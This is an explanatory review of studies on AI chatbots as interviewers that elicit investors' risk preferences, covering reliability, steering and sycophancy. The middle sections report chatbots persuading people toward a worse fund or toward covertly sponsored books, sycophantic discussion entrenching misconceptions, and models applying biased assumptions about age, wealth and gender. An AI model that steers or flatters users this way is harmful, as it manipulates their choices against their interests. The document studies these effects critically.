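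In *Validity of Chatbot Use for Mental Health Assessment* (Schick, 2022), 146 young adults answered the same questions about distress and drinking with a chatbot, on a web form and on paper, in varying order. The reported agreement across the three versions was 0.96 to 1.00, where 1 is perfect. These figures seem to describe the reliability of a person's average score across all three versions. On one distress scale, any two versions correlated at 0.87 to 0.89, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, three measurements with a reliability of 0.88 have a combined reliability of 0.96.

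People also completed the versions only about a minute apart, so they could remember their earlier answers. The trial is better evidence that the chatbot introduced no bias, because average scores were nearly the same in all three versions and people did not present themselves in a better light to the chatbot. But the chatbot took 265 seconds on average, compared with 129 for the web form.

Moving a form into a chat window therefore seems to have little effect on its reliability, and layout may matter as much as the chat. None of the three trials measured whether people gave the same answers weeks later.

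### Letting a language model reword the questions

People tire of hearing the same questions every day. Yun, Paasche-Orlow and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping Users Engaged During Repeated Interviews by a Virtual Agent*, used language models to vary the wording. Over two weeks, 105 Americans had daily conversations with an animated character that asked them eight questions about depression. A third always heard the standard wording. For the others, the character chose at random from alternatives written by ChatGPT and GPT-3. Half of this second group also heard jokes and small talk. The models wrote 178 alternatives, and 67 remained after a psychologist checked them and the researchers removed any that seemed dangerous.

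Alpha was 0.76 with the standard wording and 0.65 with the varied wording. By the Spearman–Brown formula, about 14 varied questions would match the reliability of the eight fixed ones. Some of the alternatives asked about something different, such as whether people's sleep patterns had changed instead of how often they had felt depressed in the past seven days. Someone can sleep badly without being depressed. Other alternatives asked about the past day rather than the past week.

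Yun and colleagues still conclude that the varied questions are reliable and valid, because scores correlated at 0.80 or more with a second depression questionnaire in every group. But that correlation comes from a statistical model that separates the depression that all eight questions measure from the error in each one, so it would not show much of the extra noise.

Varied wording may have kept more people in the study. With the standard wording, 80% completed the required seven conversations, compared with 97% of those who heard varied questions and 89% of those who also heard the jokes. These differences could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Someone designing a retest might accept a little more noise if fewer people dropped out. An AI that composes questions during the conversation would probably add more noise than the varied wording did, since no psychologist checks its questions first.

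### Fixed questions with free follow-ups

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) compared human interviewers with a small language model that wrote its own follow-up questions. They interviewed 41 students by text chat about times when the students had needed help with their studies. Each student chatted with either the model or one of two people who had some training but were not experts. All the interviewers used the same guide and main questions.

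The AI took about 3 seconds to produce a question, compared with 39 seconds for the human interviewers. It asked an average of 31 questions per interview, while the humans asked 14, although the median interview lasted about 28 minutes with both. The students wrote 65% more text in total for the AI. Coders who did not know whether an AI or a human had asked the questions rated the answers equally relevant. They rated the answers to human interviewers slightly more specific, at 3.8 out of 5 compared with 3.6. That difference could be due to chance, but with so few students, the true human advantage could be as large as 0.7 points.

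More answers should make the measurement more reliable. If every answer were a separate measurement of the same preference, going from 14 answers to 31 would raise a reliability of 0.60 to 0.77. The real gain would be smaller, because many of the extra questions asked for more detail about the same incident.

The AI also caused problems that the human interviewers did not. Five of the 20 students it interviewed skipped questions, 22 times in all, while nobody skipped a question from a human. Guven and colleagues suggest that refusing a machine may feel less rude, or that its follow-ups became repetitive. If a client skips different questions each time, two interviews will not cover the same questions. On the first day the AI repeated questions, and in one interview it wrote long, off-topic passages. Guven and colleagues discarded that day's four AI interviews and revised the system, so their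 results describe only the revised version.

### An AI adviser and three invented investors

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) is the trial closest to financial advice. The AI had a list of investment preferences to ask about, such as industry and acceptable risk, and worded its own questions. The researchers analysed data from 60 participants, who played invented investors instead of answering for themselves. One investor wanted fast-growing healthcare companies, one wanted steady income from established companies, and one took risks on undervalued companies whose performance follows the economy.

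Each participant read a description of 150 to 200 words that implied three preferences. The AI then asked questions until it had covered its list, which typically took about five minutes, and a language model summarised the answers as an investor profile. Accuracy is the share of the three preferences that were correct in the profile. The right answers were known, as they were for the receipts and floor plans in Conrad and Schober's laboratory. A human financial expert did the same task with a few participants.

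| Investor | Human expert | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in healthcare | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Steady income | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Risk-taking | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Guessing at random would score 0.50, so the AI learned almost nothing about the risk-taker.

The expert interviewed only three participants per investor, for a total of nine preferences each. The scores of 0.78 and 0.89 are seven and eight out of nine, so a single mistake changes a score by 0.11. The AI and the expert don't clearly differ on the first two investors. The gap for the risk-taker is harder to attribute to chance, because someone whose true accuracy was 0.53 would get at least eight out of nine right only about 3% of the time.

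Both the participants and the AI contributed to the failures. Some participants confused growth stocks, which investors buy because they expect fast growth, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company is worth. Others confused cyclical stocks, which follow the ups and downs of the economy, with non-cyclical ones. The AI sometimes recorded preferences that contradicted what the participant had told it, usually when the participant seemed unsure or gave conflicting answers. For example, one investor was interested in companies that sell non-essential consumer goods but chose non-cyclical stocks, although sales of those goods depend heavily on the economy.

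A clarifying question could have resolved a conflict like this, and Takayanagi and colleagues propose that future systems detect contradictions. A fixed questionnaire using the same terms would probably have confused the same participants. The trial didn't include one, so it can't show which method would have handled the risk-taker better.

In the second half of the trial, participants discussed four stocks with an AI adviser and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest in each. Takayanagi and colleagues compared these rankings with an expert's view of which stocks suited the invented investor, scoring agreement from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). The average score was 0.11 when the adviser had no profile of the investor and 0.31 when it had one. When the profile had most of the preferences right, the average was 0.48, but when it did not, the average was −0.23, which was lower than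 with no profile.

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that an adviser with a wrong profile directs people to unsuitable stocks. That may well be right, but participants' own confusion could also explain the result. Someone who confused growth with value stocks would have misled the AI in the first half and might then have ranked the stocks badly even without its advice. Comparing how participants with bad profiles did when the adviser could not see those profiles could help check this, but Takayanagi and colleagues do not report those results.

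Participants could not tell a better adviser from a worse one. On a seven-point scale, they rated the adviser with a profile 5.7 for understanding their needs and the one without a profile 5.8. In a separate comparison, they were more eager to use an extroverted adviser again than a conscientious one (5.5 against 4.9), although they ranked the stocks worse after talking to the extroverted one (0.12 against 0.26). The fact that clients like an AI interviewer is therefore weak evidence that it has understood them.

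Assigned profiles make accuracy easy to score, but they can't show whether people's real preferences are stable, because an invented investor's preferences are fixed by the description. The participants also had no savings at stake and no doubts of their own about what they wanted. The AI was Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even in 2024 and is far behind current models, so 0.53 is a poor estimate of what today's AI advisers would score. A better model would probably misrecord fewer answers, but participants would still confuse the terms unless the model detected the confusion and explained them.

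### Open interviews about people's own views

Wuttke, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Conversational Interviewing*, asked people in Germany for their own opinions on migration. The AI had a guide with core questions and chose its follow-ups freely. Interviews lasted about ten minutes and were followed by a standard survey on the same topic. Of 1,039 people assigned to a voice interview, a typed chat or a choice between the two, only 571 remained in the analysis. The researchers could not match the interview to the survey for about a quarter of people, because matching relied on an identification number that people had to type in. Others gave up, especially those assigned to voice.

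Participants who finished rated the AI interview at least as highly as the survey on most points, and a large majority felt that it captured their views better. But many would prefer a survey next time, especially those who had typed their answers. Typing takes effort, and their messages became steadily shorter after about the tenth exchange. An adviser who wants to repeat an interview every year needs clients who are willing to come back, and the later questions in a long chat are less useful if people answer them briefly.

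The interviews brought out differences that the survey scale missed. Supporters of the Social Democrats (SPD) and the liberal FDP were fairly close on average on an 11-point scale from making immigration easier to restricting it. But social cohesion made up 19% of the points SPD supporters raised and only 9% of those FDP supporters raised. Two investors who both tick "average risk" might likewise have different reasons. The percentages are group averages from one interview per person. A respondent who talked about housing might talk about border security a month later, and an adviser could mistake a similar shift in a client's answers for a change of mind.

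### When the model changes, the interviewer changes

OpenAI released GPT-5 shortly before Wuttke and colleagues were due to start, so they tried it with the instructions they had developed for the older GPT-4o and found it a markedly worse interviewer. It failed to keep the conversation focused and asked so many follow-up questions that interviews ran far too long, so they went back to GPT-4o. GPT-5 might have done well with instructions written for it, but a model that is better in general can still be worse at a particular interview.

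Researchers cannot always use the same model throughout a study. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), an AI interviewed each participant for about an hour on ten areas of their life and personality. DeepSeek-R1 interviewed the first group, but the developer then withdrew it from its programming interface, so DeepSeek-V4 interviewed the second group with the same instructions. Companies can also update a model without telling anyone. Guven and colleagues ran their model on their own computers partly to avoid these problems.

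An investor's score may change between March and September only because a different model interviewed her, which can't happen with a printed questionnaire. If the new model made every client sound slightly more cautious, an adviser could wrongly conclude that all the clients had become more cautious.

### What the interviews can predict

According to Wuttke and colleagues, Chopra and Haaland (2023) used GPT-4 as the interviewer and found that the interview data predicted individual people's behaviour six months later. The interviews must have captured something lasting, because pure noise could not predict behaviour. This does not show that they were highly reliable, since a measure with a reliability of only 0.25 can still correlate at up to 0.50 with later behaviour.

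*AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment via LLM-Based Interviews* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) tested how well an interview helps to predict taste. Thirty people in their twenties each rated 300 photographs from 1 to 5. An AI then asked each of them 35 questions in a typed chat about what they liked in pictures and in life in general. A system used each person's interview and 255 of their ratings to predict their other 45.

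Predictions by Abe and colleagues' system were off by 0.549 points on average, compared with 0.561 for a simpler system that used only the images and ratings. They call the interview crucial because their system was significantly better than the simpler one only when the interview was included. But removing the interview raised the error by just 0.003 points, to 0.552, so the conversation added almost nothing once the system had 255 plain ratings. It might add more for an adviser, who usually has only a few answers from each client.

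More than two weeks later, the participants rated the 45 photographs again. Their second ratings were further from their first ones than the system's predictions had been. Abe and colleagues infer that an AI may capture a person's taste at a given moment better than the person can later. Measurement error could also explain this result. Suppose each rating is a stable preference plus an independent error with standard deviation s. A prediction that matched the stable preference exactly would differ from the first rating only by that rating's error, which has a standard deviation of s. The second rating has its own error, so the difference between the two ratings would have a standard deviation of √2 × s, or about 1.41s. A system that averages out errors over hundreds of ratings can therefore come closer to a person's first ratings than their second ratings do, even if the person knows their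 own taste just as well.

A financial adviser mainly wants to know how a client will make decisions. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* concludes that interviews reveal people's traits but not the rules by which they decide. If that holds for investing, an AI could correctly describe a client as adventurous and still not know whether she would sell in a market crash.

### Both methods, twice each

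The most direct test would give the same people a fixed questionnaire and an AI conversation about their own preferences, and then repeat both. None of these trials did this. Abe and colleagues repeated the ratings but not the interview. Zarouali and colleagues and Yun and colleagues questioned people day after day, but each person used only one method.

Two smaller projects compared both methods in the same people on a single occasion. *ConvScale* (2026) compared 18 people's own answers on a scale of self-efficacy (confidence in one's ability to cope) with scores an AI derived from interviewing them. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) compared a 50-item personality questionnaire with an AI's assessment after a conversation. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.58, depending on the trait. Average scores matched for three of the five traits but not for extraversion and agreeableness.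 The paper lists the conversation's retest reliability as still to be tested.

If people complete the conversation and the questionnaire only once each, the correlation between the two can't show how reliable the conversation is. Suppose the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and correlates at 0.50 with the conversation. The conversation might measure the same trait but with a lot of noise, in which case its reliability would be 0.50² / 0.80, or about 0.31. Or it might give almost the same score every time but measure a somewhat different trait. Repeating the conversation would distinguish the two cases, because the retest correlation would be about 0.31 in the first and close to 1 in the second.

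## Experiments and usage records on steering and sycophancy

A chatbot whose scores hardly vary may still distort them through steering or sycophancy. Steering means pulling the person towards the chatbot's own leaning. Sycophancy means reinforcing whatever the person happened to say first, so that a passing mood becomes a firm statement.

### One nervous remark, two conversations

Suppose the investor reads about falling share prices in September and begins the conversation by saying that stocks make her a bit nervous. An agent that leans towards stocks replies that people who won't need their money for 25 years can usually wait out a fall. It asks whether she would regret missing the recovery, and she supposes she would. By the end, she describes herself as willing to take above-average risks.

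A sycophantic agent tells her that being nervous is very sensible and asks what worries her most. She remembers an uncle who lost his savings in a crash. The agent replies that she clearly understands the danger, and ten minutes later she is unwilling to take any risk.

If she had read good news instead, the first agent would have led her to much the same answer. The second agent would have praised her confidence, and she might have ended up bolder than ever.

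Suppose her stable answer is 5 on a 0–10 scale, but her mood makes it 6 in March and 4 in September. A form would record a fall of two points. A steering agent that moves everyone halfway towards 7 would record 6.5 and 5.5, a fall of one point. A sycophantic agent that doubles everyone's distance from the middle of the scale would record 7 and 3, a fall of four points.

An adviser who looked only at how much the client's answers moved would prefer the steering agent, although its average is a point too high. The retest correlation would not reveal either problem. The steering agent halves both the true differences between clients and the errors, while the sycophantic agent doubles both, so the correlation is the same as on the form, ignoring answers that would fall outside the scale. It falls only if the agent exaggerates clients' moods more than their underlying preferences. If similar people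 had filled in a form, researchers could detect this kind of steering by comparing the average answers and this kind of sycophancy by comparing their spread.

Sycophancy can also cancel the benefit of asking more questions. If one answer has a reliability of 0.50, ten answers with independent errors would have a combined reliability of 0.91. But if the agent keeps agreeing with a respondent's first remark and the next nine answers follow from it, the combined reliability stays close to 0.50. Cronbach's alpha would still be almost perfect, because all ten answers would agree.

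### How far a chatbot can move a choice

Some of the clearest evidence on steering in a financial decision comes from an experiment in which one choice was correct. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had online participants set up a savings plan and choose between two funds that followed the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and kept 9% of the final value, while the other charged 6 units per purchase and kept 3%.

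The first fund is better for someone who invests 50 units at a time, because (50 − 2) × 0.91 is 43.7, while the second fund gives (50 − 6) × 0.97, or 42.7. If the person invests 100 instead, the second fund is better, with 91.2 against 89.2. Since both funds rise and fall with the same index, these rankings don't depend on how the market performs or how much risk the person likes.

Greubel and colleagues asked participants to choose between two funds, one better than the other. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. Other participants first exchanged messages with an adviser, either OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another participant who earned a commission. The researchers randomly assigned the fund that the adviser had to promote. The table shows the share of people who chose the better fund.

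| Adviser | Promoted the better fund | Promoted the worse fund |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Human on commission | 80% | 49% |

When Greubel and colleagues asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it was right 99% of the time, so an inability to identify the better fund doesn't explain the chatbot's bad advice. The gap between humans and the chatbot narrowed but didn't close when they recruited 200 people who reported working as financial advisers.

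The effect is large compared with that of wording. If a chatbot promoted one fund or the other at random, which fund it promoted would account for about 29% of the variation in people's choices. By the same calculation, the gain and loss descriptions discussed earlier accounted for about 5%.

Disclosure made no measurable difference. Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that someone playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on what the participant chose, but they didn't know which choice triggered it.

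Many participants probably could not work out the fees and sensibly relied on the adviser. People may be harder to influence on how much risk they like, since they are supposed to know that best. But if many have no settled view until someone asks, they may rely on the adviser for that too.

Choosing a book is closer to stating a preference, because only the reader can say which one she wants. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular e-book readers pick a title from a real catalogue. They secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. The results were as follows:

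| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 27% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 41% |

Moving from a search page to a neutral chat made little difference, and the four-point gap could be due to chance. The instruction to persuade changed the choices of about 34% of readers. Salvi and colleagues used five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found no significant differences between them.

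Only 22% of readers who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, as did 15% of those who talked to the subtle one. These readers also valued their chosen books about as much as other readers did. When Salvi and colleagues offered readers a dollar instead of the book, between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. That share fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups after readers learned which books had been sponsored, so most of those who had kept a book still kept it.

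This weakens the earlier suggestion to check clients' answers by showing them those answers and the agent's arguments a week later and asking whether they still agree. People can stand by a choice that a random label led them to make. They may have been right to, since a reader can enjoy a book that a chatbot pushed on her. But that wouldn't reassure an adviser about a risk score, which is supposed to describe the client before anyone tried to influence her.

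Neither experiment followed people beyond a single session, but *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) contacted some participants again after 10 days. The study first asked Americans in full-time work to rate their agreement with ten common misconceptions about investing, such as the idea that past performance reliably predicts the market, on a scale from −100 to 100. GPT-4o then argued against the one each person held most strongly. Agreement fell by about 30 points more than it did for a neutral statement the same person discussed with a chatbot, and the correction was still visible at the follow-up. The paper also cites an experiment in which AI conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, with effects lasting two months.

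Lasting effects would complicate any comparison between a chat and a form. If the agent talked the investor into taking more risk and she remained persuaded, her answers on a form a week later would reflect the same influence. The agreement between the two methods would then seem to confirm the chatbot's score.

### Leanings that nobody asked for

The agents in these experiments had instructions to steer people, but an ordinary assistant without such instructions can still steer them if it has its own bias.

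In *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) had three models each fill in an investor questionnaire from the American broker Charles Schwab 100 times. When told only that they were an individual investor, GPT-4o scored an average of 24.7 for risk tolerance, Gemini 1.5 Pro 20.0 and Llama 3.1 19.7. The gap of about five points is nearly a fifth of the difference between GPT-4o's scores when it was told to be risk-averse (11.4) and risk-seeking (39.0). All three models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

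The models' assumptions about different people may matter more. GPT-4o averaged 29.9 when it answered as someone in their twenties and 19.9 as someone in their fifties. It averaged 13.2 as someone with below-average wealth and 29.6 as someone with above-average wealth, although wealth is more relevant to risk capacity than to risk tolerance.

The models in this test were role-playing, not interviewing anyone. But an AI interviewer that made the same assumptions might read a vague answer from a 25-year-old as bold and the same answer from a 55-year-old as cautious. As in the earlier model, this kind of bias can raise the retest correlation while making the scores less valid.

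More recent models also have leanings, and these affect their advice. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and compared the 29 that were capable and consistent enough to give meaningful scores with 547 people. The models were slightly more risk-averse than the people and varied less.

Fish and colleagues gave the models a 30-item survey that asks how likely one is to do things such as take a skydiving class, then had them advise people on real dilemmas. In one, a person was considering paying to train for a new career but feared wasting time and money, which would also affect their wife. Models with higher survey scores recommended the riskier course more often, by about 5 percentage points for each extra point on the survey's seven-point scale (95% interval roughly 1 to 10). The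 models' choices between lotteries did not predict their advice, just as lottery choices did not predict which advice people preferred.

Grok 4.20's replies were about four times as likely as GPT-5.6 Terra's to be the riskier of a pair. An investor who discussed her savings with one model and later with the other could get quite different advice, without either company having told its model to push her.

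A model's leanings also depend on what people ask it. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a representative sample wrote their own requests for help with saving and investing. GPT-5.2's answers would have moved them towards diversified share funds, larger savings buffers and fewer shares as they aged, much as textbook theory recommends. Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, asked several models for stock recommendations every day and got undiversified portfolios, chosen mainly from companies with a lot of media attention. The same model may therefore recommend diversified funds to a client who asks how to save for retirement and an undiversified portfolio to one who asks which shares to buy.

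Some of the differences come from what the model assumes about the person asking. *AI Financial Advice* found that the recommended share of stocks differed between men and women. Two thirds of the gap came from differences in the requests they wrote, and one third came from the gender label alone. The effect of a label, like the assumptions about age, would repeat at every interview.

### Opinions that harden when people discuss them

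An agent can distort an answer even if it doesn't favor one. In a second experiment by Ross and colleagues, participants stated a misconception and then spent a few minutes on one of four tasks. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to correct them, some discussed the belief with a chatbot that had no such instructions, and some wrote down their reasons in a text box without getting a reply. A baseline group defined financial terms. The researchers counted a belief as entrenched if the person's agreement rose by at least five points.

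| What participants did | Average change relative to baseline | Beliefs entrenched |
|---|---|---|
| Defined financial terms | – | 11% |
| Wrote down their reasons | +1 | 20% |
| Discussed the belief with a chatbot | +2 | 28% |
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct them | −49 | 8% |

The chatbot that only discussed the belief barely changed the average, but it more than doubled the share of people who became surer of their mistake. The other participants must have become less sure, or the average would have clearly risen. A researcher who checked only the average would have concluded that the conversation was harmless.

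About half of the extra entrenchment also occurred when people wrote down their reasons and got no reply. This is a concern for conversational elicitation, which relies on people explaining themselves. Even a neutral interviewer may leave a nervous client more nervous by asking why she feels that way than a tick-box would.

The other half came from the chatbot, and it may not have been sycophancy in the strict sense. GPT-4o sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed with the same misconception when Ross and colleagues asked about it repeatedly, so it may have agreed with some participants by chance. Ross and colleagues suggest instead that people take a discussion without objections as a sign that their belief is reasonable. Their data don't show which explanation is right.

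The experiment concerned beliefs about facts, and this chatbot did not hold a long conversation. Willingness to take risks might harden less than those beliefs, because people can draw on years of their own behaviour. It might also harden more, because no fact can contradict it.

Fish and colleagues tested directly for sycophancy about risk, checking whether the models recommended riskier courses to people who were more willing to take risks. They detected no such effect, but their estimate was an extra 3 percentage points for each point on the person's own survey, with a 95% interval from about −1.5 to 8. The data are therefore consistent with an influence as strong as that of the model's own leaning.

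The test was also easy for the models to pass, because they were given a single written dilemma without the author's survey answers and replied only once. In a real interview, a sycophantic agent would receive the client's view in the first message and could agree with it over the next twenty.

Users can produce a similar result even when the model doesn't flatter them. The experiment in *The Double-Edged Mind* gave 374 people either a chatbot, a search engine or no extra source of information before they made investment decisions. Those with a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay invested, and the paper concludes that chatbots also strengthen confirmation-seeking, the habit of looking for support for what one already thinks. If the nervous investor asks which investments are safest in a crash, even an honest answer will give her more reasons to be nervous. Similarly,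 most of the gap between men and women in *AI Financial Advice* came from what they had asked for.

### What counts as steering in ChatGPT records

Experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers arrange the conversation. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) covers everyday use, drawing on the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and Europe who had requested their data from OpenAI under European privacy law. The histories contain about 825,000 turns, each a message and a reply. Finance was the second most common topic, after health.

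Karnam and colleagues classed 18.3% of turns as successful steering and 24.6% as failed attempts, so users went along with about 43% of the attempts. In the other 57.1% of turns, ChatGPT did not try to steer the user.

These numbers measure something different from the experiments, so they are less alarming than they may seem. Karnam and colleagues counted a steering attempt whenever ChatGPT ended its reply with a follow-up question or asked for more information, and they counted the attempt as successful if the user accepted the suggestion or supplied the information. By this definition, ChatGPT successfully steers a user if it offers to put a list of funds into a table and she says yes, or if it asks when she plans to retire and she answers.

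By this definition, a good interviewer would steer in nearly every turn, because an interviewer's job is to ask questions and get answers. The records show who decides where the conversation goes next. They don't show whether anyone's opinion changed, which would require knowing what the user thought beforehand.

GPT-4o's labels matched those of human coders on 75% of a sample of 262 turns, so roughly one label in four may be wrong. The participants were also heavy users, with at least 100 conversations each.

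Before the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, users followed at least one suggestion in about 11% of conversations. Afterwards, the share rose to almost 50%. An assistant that proposes the next topic more often has more chances to influence which experiences a client thinks about, even if it never recommends anything.

### Investors who moved into index funds

*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) uses data on what people did after talking to an AI. An American wealth-management platform introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and Baldinger linked investors' questions and the assistant's answers to their trades and holdings. Gupta, who supervises Baldinger's doctorate, writes in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that the data cover all the accounts investors had connected to the platform, including those at other institutions.

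Because investors started using the assistant at different times, Baldinger could compare how investments changed among people who had started with how they changed over the same period among people who had not (a staggered difference-in-differences design). Using the assistant increased investment in index funds relative to individual stocks by 7.6 percentage points.

The change seems to have been good for them. An index fund spreads money over many companies, so one company's failure does less damage. Investors who hold only a few stocks can expect a lower return than they could get for the same risk. That shortfall fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by 1.01 points for people with less diversified portfolios.

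Baldinger mentions in the introduction that sycophantic answers might only affirm what investors already believed and leave their behaviour unchanged. An average shift of this size is hard to reconcile with that. The shift could still be partly a matter of timing, since someone who has just decided to reorganise her portfolio has a good reason to start asking an assistant about index funds. The design removes lasting differences between early and late users, but it can't fully remove the effect of a decision that prompts both the first question and the trade.

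Even if the assistant caused the whole shift, the result shows only that it influenced people, not how well it measured their preferences. An assistant that recommended index funds to everyone, whatever they told it, could have produced the same 7.6-point shift. Gupta attributes the effect to personalised advice, but an assistant can tailor advice to someone's holdings and tax position without knowing how they feel about losses.

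We can call the change beneficial only because its benefit hardly depends on an investor's preferences. A cautious investor can keep most of her money in savings and the rest in an index fund, and a bold one can put everything into the fund. Both are usually better off than with a handful of stocks at the same level of risk. A risk-tolerance measure is meant to show which of the two a client resembles, and the assistant has no textbook answer to recommend for that question.

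A shared pull towards the same funds could even make that job harder. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, a set of slides by He (2026), compares normal trading with trading during ChatGPT outages. During outages, small investors' trading volume fell by about 6% and measures of disagreement about the same stock rose. He describes ChatGPT as a "belief homogenizer". Outages also cut people off from quick summaries of the same news, which would increase disagreement even if ChatGPT favoured no particular view. But if that description is right, people who talk to the same model are becoming more alike, at least in their beliefs about the market. If their stated risk tolerance also became more alike, it would be harder to measure reliably, as it is among the similar clients of a single firm.

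### Whether neutral instructions are enough

Developers can reply that these faults come from particular prompts and models. An AI interviewer that measures risk tolerance would have no sponsor and would be instructed to stay neutral, and further training could remove any remaining bias or flattery.

Some evidence supports the reply. Salvi and colleagues' neutral chatbot produced almost the same choices as a search page, so a chat window alone doesn't steer people very far. Greubel and colleagues' model gave excellent advice when nobody told it which fund to promote. All three of Cho and colleagues' models largely dropped their defaults once given a stated attitude to risk. They scored between 9 and 11 as risk-averse investors and between 34 and 39 as risk-seeking ones.

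That last result helps less than it seems to, because an interviewer doesn't have the client's attitude yet. It is most likely to rely on its own assumptions when her answers are vague, and vague answers are the reason for having a conversation.

Problems also remained under neutral instructions. Ross and colleagues' discussion chatbot had no instructions to change anyone's mind, yet it entrenched more beliefs than silence did. Fish and colleagues repeated their tests with three versions of each prompt, and the models' survey scores still predicted how risky their advice was. A prompt that asks for neutrality might do better than the prompts in either study, but it has to be tested on people, and checking that the average answer stays the same would not be enough.

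Developers also can't treat steering and sycophancy separately. In Ross and colleagues' experiment, every chatbot increased entrenchment except the one that argued against people. Arguing back is a good solution when someone has a misconception. But when a client says she is nervous about stocks, there is no expert answer to move her towards, so an agent that argues back replaces sycophancy with steering. It could instead ask everyone for a reason on each side, which would at least stop it from choosing which feelings to question.

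Better models won't necessarily solve the problem either. Fish and colleagues found that more capable models have more coherent attitudes to risk. Greater coherence should reduce the noise a model adds from one conversation to the next, but it also makes any remaining bias more consistent, so a retest would not reveal it.

An easy precaution is to have clients rate themselves on a fixed scale before the agent says anything. The difference between that rating and the final one shows how far the conversation moved each person, though not whether it corrected a misunderstanding or created a new opinion. The first rating may also influence the final one, because people may stick to a number they have already given. Researchers can measure this effect by asking only a random half of the clients for a first rating.

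## Audits of what AI advisers do with an unreliable answer

Even an interviewer that never steered or flattered anyone would record some mistaken answers, and an adviser would then base portfolios on them. If the stock share depends heavily on one answer, an error in that answer distorts the portfolio. Bakshi and colleagues measured how strongly AI models respond to a single answer, using households that had answered the American survey's risk question in both 2007 and 2009.

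### One changed line in the prompt

They drew 800 households with at least $5,000 in financial assets. Each prompt asked a model to act as a financial adviser and listed the client's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets, followed by the risk question and one answer. The model replied with a single number, the percentage of the financial assets to hold in stocks. Each household's two prompts differed only in that answer. For the first 200 households, they also sent each prompt twice, to see how much the advice varied when nothing had changed. The results, in percentage points of stocks, were as follows:

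| Model | Advice swing | Average change where the answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

The models' randomness explains little of the swing, since repeating a prompt moved the advice by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Rewriting the prompt, for example so that the client spoke in the first person, made little difference. The 2008 crisis doesn't explain the result either. People in Berlin and Basel gave 0–10 ratings six months apart, and the change in rating alone moved the advice by 11 to 18 points.

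The differences between repeated prompts were small partly because the prompts were tidy. In *AI Financial Advice*, GPT-5.2 answered each participant's own request five times in free text, and a second model converted the answers into numbers. The recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points across the five runs. If the variation follows a bell curve, two runs would differ by about 7 points on average. Only 40% of participants mentioned risk preferences when they asked how to invest. In everyday use, the advice a client gets may therefore also change because the model's answers vary randomly, or because she mentions risk one day and not the next.

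Bakshi and colleagues also described 100 households to the models eleven times each, once with each rating from 0 to 10. Each extra point on the scale raised the recommended stock share by 5 to 8 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks to every client who answered 0, whatever their age or wealth. Among real households with similar circumstances, one extra point on the scale is associated with a stock share only 0.9 percentage points higher. What real households hold is a weak standard for good advice, though, because many people leave their portfolios alone for years.

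Younger clients got the least stable advice. Averaged over the models, the advice swing was 20 points for clients under 40 and 10 points for those aged 60 and over. Younger clients changed their answers more often, and each change moved the models' advice more, because the models capped the stock share of older clients. Poorer households also had larger swings, but most of that gap disappeared in comparisons of households with the same age, income and education.

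### How much else the models consider

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, tested whether models use the rest of a client's profile. They invented 1,000 clients whose characteristics, such as age, income and savings, varied almost independently of one another. GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 then built a portfolio for each client from 20 investment products. Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted each allocation from the client's characteristics, and calculated what share s of the predictive weight each characteristic had. They summarised the shares as

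concentration = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₖ²

This concentration measure equals 1 when a single characteristic decides everything. For GPT-4o's stock allocations it was 0.78. One characteristic with 88% of the weight would account for nearly all of that, since 0.88² is 0.77. In most of the models, stated risk tolerance had between 57% and 88% of the weight and income had very little. The full GPT-5.4 spread the weight more evenly than the others. When the models had to search the web first, their portfolios were more diversified, but GPT-4o's stock allocations depended even more heavily on a few characteristics.

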